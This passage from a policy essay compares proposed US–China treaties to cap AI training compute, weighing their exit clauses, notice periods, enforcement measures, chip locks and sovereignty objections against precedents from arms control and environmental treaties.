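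MIRI's draft keeps its limits in place unless both great powers agree to relax them, whereas Finke's lets them lapse unless the members agree to continue. A fixed term makes it easier for China to accept a limit while it is behind, and for the United States to give up some economic growth, because neither commitment would be permanent. But a member that wanted to end Finke's agreement could reject every proposed condition and wait for it to expire. Finke also expects developers to use the time to prepare if they are confident the cap will expire.

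A cap that limits compute but not research could become much less effective over five years. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, a training run at an unchanged cap would achieve as much after five years as a run 243 (3⁵) times larger would have achieved at the start.

It is also hard to say when the cap could safely rise. Finke considers making a low number of harmful AI incidents a condition for raising it, but notes that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. Tests can mislead too. In one trial he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

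Even with perfect tests, members would have strategic reasons to disagree about when to declare AI safe. A country that expected to win a renewed race would want to do so sooner than one that needed time to catch up. Finke gives the final say to the members instead of the new organisation, which makes the agreement easier to join but does not settle that dispute.

### Lighter proposals

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, would have at least the United States and China promise now to act later, if AI came too close to escaping human control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, developed the idea after reviewing other proposals. The pause would begin when AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*

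This suits a government that doubts the danger, because it gives up nothing unless the danger appears. But many safety institutes are government bodies, and a government that wanted to keep racing could press its own institute to stay quiet. The leading state would normally reach the dangerous level first, and a pause that let the follower catch up would erase the leader's advantage just when it seemed most valuable. Inspectors would have to be ready well before that point, since even MIRI's draft allows states 120 days to register their chips and move them into declared buildings.

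The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. It argues that AI would need far more computing power to improve itself rapidly, so even a coarse limit would cause a useful delay. Data centres that large are visible from space, which would ease suspicions of cheating. The post answers the economic objection by arguing that businesses will need years to absorb what current models can do, and that a slowdown would give AI companies' revenue time to catch up with their spending. It acknowledges that share prices would probably fall.

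A cap on additions might be easier to accept than a cap on totals. Suppose, hypothetically, that the United States has 40 gigawatts of AI data centres, China has 10, and each may add 10. The American lead stays at 30 gigawatts, but the ratio falls from 4:1 to 2.5:1. The United States could say it had kept its lead, and China could say it was catching up. However, both could still do more computing with the same electricity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

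Amodei's plan for pacing, though not a treaty text, addresses the leader's fear of being overtaken more directly than the others do. American companies would slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as wanting companies to set standards voluntarily while legislation proceeds. This slowdown needs no exit clause because it ends when China gets close. That could easily be when AI is most dangerous, and in the meantime the plan offers China nothing it could lose by refusing to cooperate.

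| Proposal | Duration and exit | Motive it addresses best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited; 12 months' notice and loss of chips | Hope of winning the race | A great power could ignore the exit terms |
| Finke | Five years, perhaps two more; four months' notice | Fear of outsiders or of permanent limits | A member can wait for it to end |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Pause begins when experts judge the risk unacceptable | Doubt about the danger | Begins when racing is most tempting |
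| Continuations | No exit terms | Suspicion of cheating | Better chips and algorithms |
| Amodei's plan | Ends when the lead runs out | Leader's fear of being overtaken | Offers the follower little |

### How much notice to require

Finke chose four months because of the risk that a country outside the agreement could get enough chips for a training run at the cap and start building a data centre for them. The members would then want to be free to train larger models before that country caught up. According to Epoch AI data that Finke cites, the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt data centre would take 12 months.

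Suppose the members take *r* months to notice the construction and decide to leave, and must then give *n* months' notice. If the outsider needs *b* months to build, its head start in months is

*r* + *n* − *b*

If the members notice and decide at once, so that *r* is zero, the results are:

| Notice period | Outsider builds in 4 months | Outsider builds in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | No head start | Members are free 8 months earlier |
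| 12 months | Outsider has an 8-month head start | No head start |

An eight-month head start is longer than the average American lead over China, and every month the members spend deciding adds another month. The calculation probably overstates the danger, because a country with new chips may still lack the people and data to use them well. Scher and colleagues can allow a 12-month notice period because their draft would try to keep chips away from outsiders and would permit attacks on any outsider that used them to pursue superintelligence. Finke assumes the members may be unable to prevent an outsider's build-up, and he would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

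A long notice period looks more attractive if the danger comes from the state that is leaving. If China left to race, it would already have chips and buildings, so the time needed to build them would give the United States no warning. But under a cap that limited only training, China could legally spend the notice period buying more chips, building data centres, collecting data and testing new methods in small runs. On the day the cap stopped applying, a site with 100,000 H100s could begin a run the size of GPT-4's and finish it in about six days, assuming it used 40% of the chips' capacity.

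A longer notice period would also give China more time for research. At the same rate of improvement, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 31% in four months. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by also banning the research, but inspectors would find that ban much harder to check than the removal of chips.

The United States could also prepare during China's notice period, but it could start training without limits when China did only if the treaty released both countries at the same time. A two-party treaty would do this, but under a treaty with many members, the United States would remain bound until its own notice expired. If it gave notice two months after China did, China could train without limits for two months while the United States could not. Under the Washington naval treaty, one power's notice ended the treaty for all five. The withdrawal article in MIRI's draft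 has no such rule.

An open exit would still be much less dangerous to the leader than a secret one. In Gan's scenario, a follower that restarted in secret after a two-year pause would reach the leader's frozen position in 5.7 months. If it instead gave four months' notice and kept to the pause until the notice expired, the leader would have 9.7 months' warning. A notice period is therefore useful even if it is shorter than the capability gap, but only if the departing state obeys the rules until the period ends.

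Requiring a state to cite extraordinary events before withdrawing does little to keep it in an agreement. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, explains that arms control treaties often require a departing state to give reasons but generally let it decide whether those reasons qualify. A government could call almost any major new AI model an extraordinary event.

### Easy exit and hard exit

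Helfer sees a trade-off in how easy exit clauses make it to leave. Easy exit attracts members but makes them more likely to leave when the limits become inconvenient. If leaving is very hard, some states will refuse to join, and those that join may break the rules when complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) found that 86 of 142 randomly sampled treaties, about 60%, had an exit clause. According to Helfer, the notice period was usually 12 or six months. Notice periods tended to be longer when members had a strong incentive to cheat, which political scientists call an enforcement problem. Some treaties also had a waiting period before anyone could leave. This tended to be longer when the treaty addressed a commitment problem, the risk that a government would later want to go back on its promise.

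A compute cap would have both problems, so past practice suggests giving it a long notice period and a waiting period. Finke's four-month notice period is shorter than those in about 70% of the 86 agreements. But past practice is a poor guide here, because waiting 12 months to leave would set a state back far more in AI than in most other fields. The sample also doesn't show whether the terms negotiators chose kept states in, and it excludes treaties that nobody signed because the terms were too strict.

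Evidence from environmental treaties suggests that making an agreement hard to leave deters fewer states from joining than the dilemma implies. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. A long notice period restricts a state but also reassures it that others cannot leave suddenly. That reassurance would matter even more in an AI agreement. However, the finding may not apply to AI agreements, because few of the treaties had such long notice periods and governments rarely risk their survival by signing an environmental treaty.

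Peacock and colleagues also found that states preferred the kinds of withdrawal clause they had signed before. The United States and China have both joined the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which require about three months' notice to withdraw. If the finding applies to arms control, both countries might accept a notice period of four months more readily than one of 12.

The balance of power may also affect the terms. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats the difficulty of leaving as something states can adjust to reach agreement with a rising power. China might accept a lower limit than the United States if it could leave easily once it had caught up. The United States would then be limiting itself while China grew stronger, with little protection afterwards.

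Exit terms vary widely among existing treaties. Huikuri (2023) notes that a country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a country leaves. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until November 2020. It rejoined under President Biden the following February.

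The Paris Agreement's exit rules kept the United States in for most of Trump's first term, but when he announced the withdrawal, he said the country would stop implementing the agreement immediately. A compute cap with a four-year exit process could likewise remain legally in force throughout a hostile president's term while American companies exceeded it. Rules that make exit difficult therefore depend on other governments noticing non-compliance and being willing to respond before the withdrawal takes effect.

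### Other ways to keep states in

A treaty can be written to take effect only after particular rivals have ratified it, so that no rival has to show restraint alone. This would help most in a stag hunt, where each side wants to keep the cap if the other does. The rule can also prevent a treaty from taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries and is still not in force. An AI limit could require ratification by only the United States and China, which would leave fewer countries able to block it. But the rule would not protect either country once the treaty had taken effect.

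Some drafts offer members benefits that they would lose by leaving. In MIRI's draft, only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and they could keep using them to run existing models. Under the Continuations post's proposal, other countries could build more data centres than the two leaders to serve their own people. These offers should appeal to countries that depend on imported chips, but less to the United States, which already has most of the world's AI computing power. The two leaders would benefit mainly from each other's restraint.

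Penalties can discourage states from refusing a treaty without making its terms harder to accept. Scher and colleagues propose starting with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by sanctions if necessary. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, likewise restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. Denying chips to countries outside the treaty would work best while a few companies make almost all of them. It would affect China much less if China could make enough advanced chips of its own.

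The drafters must also decide whether to write penalties into the agreement. Koremenos (2014) contrasts the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no punishment provisions, with the coffee agreements of the 1960s, which set them out in great detail, and argues that negotiators sometimes omit them on purpose. Vague penalties might make an AI agreement easier to sign, but each government would have to guess how the other would respond to a breach.

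Hosting chips abroad would make leaving physically harder. Scher and colleagues suggest that a third country could confiscate or destroy the chips on its territory if their owner left the agreement. If a state with 100,000 H100s kept only a quarter of them at home, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP after leaving would take it more than three years instead of 9.5 months. But both powers would have to trust the host not to side with the other, and a host under pressure might return the chips.

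Scher and colleagues also mention shut-off devices that would let American and Chinese officials permanently disable each other's large clusters. A milder version would build locks into new chips so that they stopped working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. If a licence lasted 30 days, a state that broke the agreement could use those chips for at most 30 more days. Such controls could do more than a long notice period to deter a state that hoped to win by leaving, because they would not depend on that state's cooperation.

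Shared locks would also create dangers. One side might shut off the other's chips in an unrelated crisis, or hackers might shut them off. A government would be especially reluctant to accept a lock on chips that its economy or armed forces relied on. The millions of chips already in use have no locks, and a state with physical access to its chips might learn to remove the locks.

States could also start with commitments that are easy to leave. Scher and colleagues outline a path that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure communications, confidentially disclose their most consequential systems each year and give notice of very large training runs. Verified limits would come later. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles an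 early part of this path, although the two countries have not made the promise about cyberattacks. Moving gradually would let them test each other's reliability, but they could stop after the easy steps, and AI would keep improving in the meantime.

### Sovereignty, enforcement and escalation

The sovereignty objection is that governments would be giving foreigners control over an important part of their economies. MIRI's two-country council avoids the UN authority that the Trump administration opposes, but American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing every training run above 10²² FLOP before it started. A Chinese official could therefore block an American project that needed only 16 H100s for about a week. The draft would allow exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology, but China could veto those too.

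Other countries would have even less control, because the United States and China could amend the treaty without their consent. Scher and colleagues reply that the council could expand and that powerful states would join only if the terms served their interests. Finke's approach gives members more say over when limits change, but each additional member is another government that can prevent agreement.

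Another objection is that a state could use the agreement's monitoring of data centres and researchers to control its own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is near, but much weaker for someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible.

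Enforcement would be hardest against the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the 2025 strikes on Iran as evidence that states act against prohibited weapons programmes. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it carried out its first nuclear test. The UN still imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. These precedents suggest that members could obstruct a small country's AI programme, but they give little reason to think that anyone could force the United States or China to stop.

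Scher and colleagues argue that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would have strong reasons to comply and to stop others. This is plausible for leaders who hold that view, but an enforcement clause is mainly useful when a leader changes their mind or a more sceptical successor takes office.

One objection to protective actions is that they could start the war that arms control is supposed to prevent. MIRI's draft tells members not to retaliate against measured attacks on AI projects, but a state that has left the agreement is not bound by that rule. The attacker would judge the evidence for itself, and the council would review the attack later. Since the council needs unanimity, the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The draft also bases pre-emptive attacks on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many lawyers would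 dispute this because the Charter refers to self-defence after an armed attack.

Scher and colleagues answer that states already attack weapons programmes they fear, whether or not a treaty mentions such attacks. Written rules would at least require an attacker to state its purpose, limit civilian harm and stop once the threat had gone. They might restrain an attacker that valued the agreement, but they would also make the threat of attack more explicit to any state considering joining. The draft also requires states to gather chips into declared buildings. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that such sites are easier to disable, but a government that feared a surprise attack could refuse to join for that reason.
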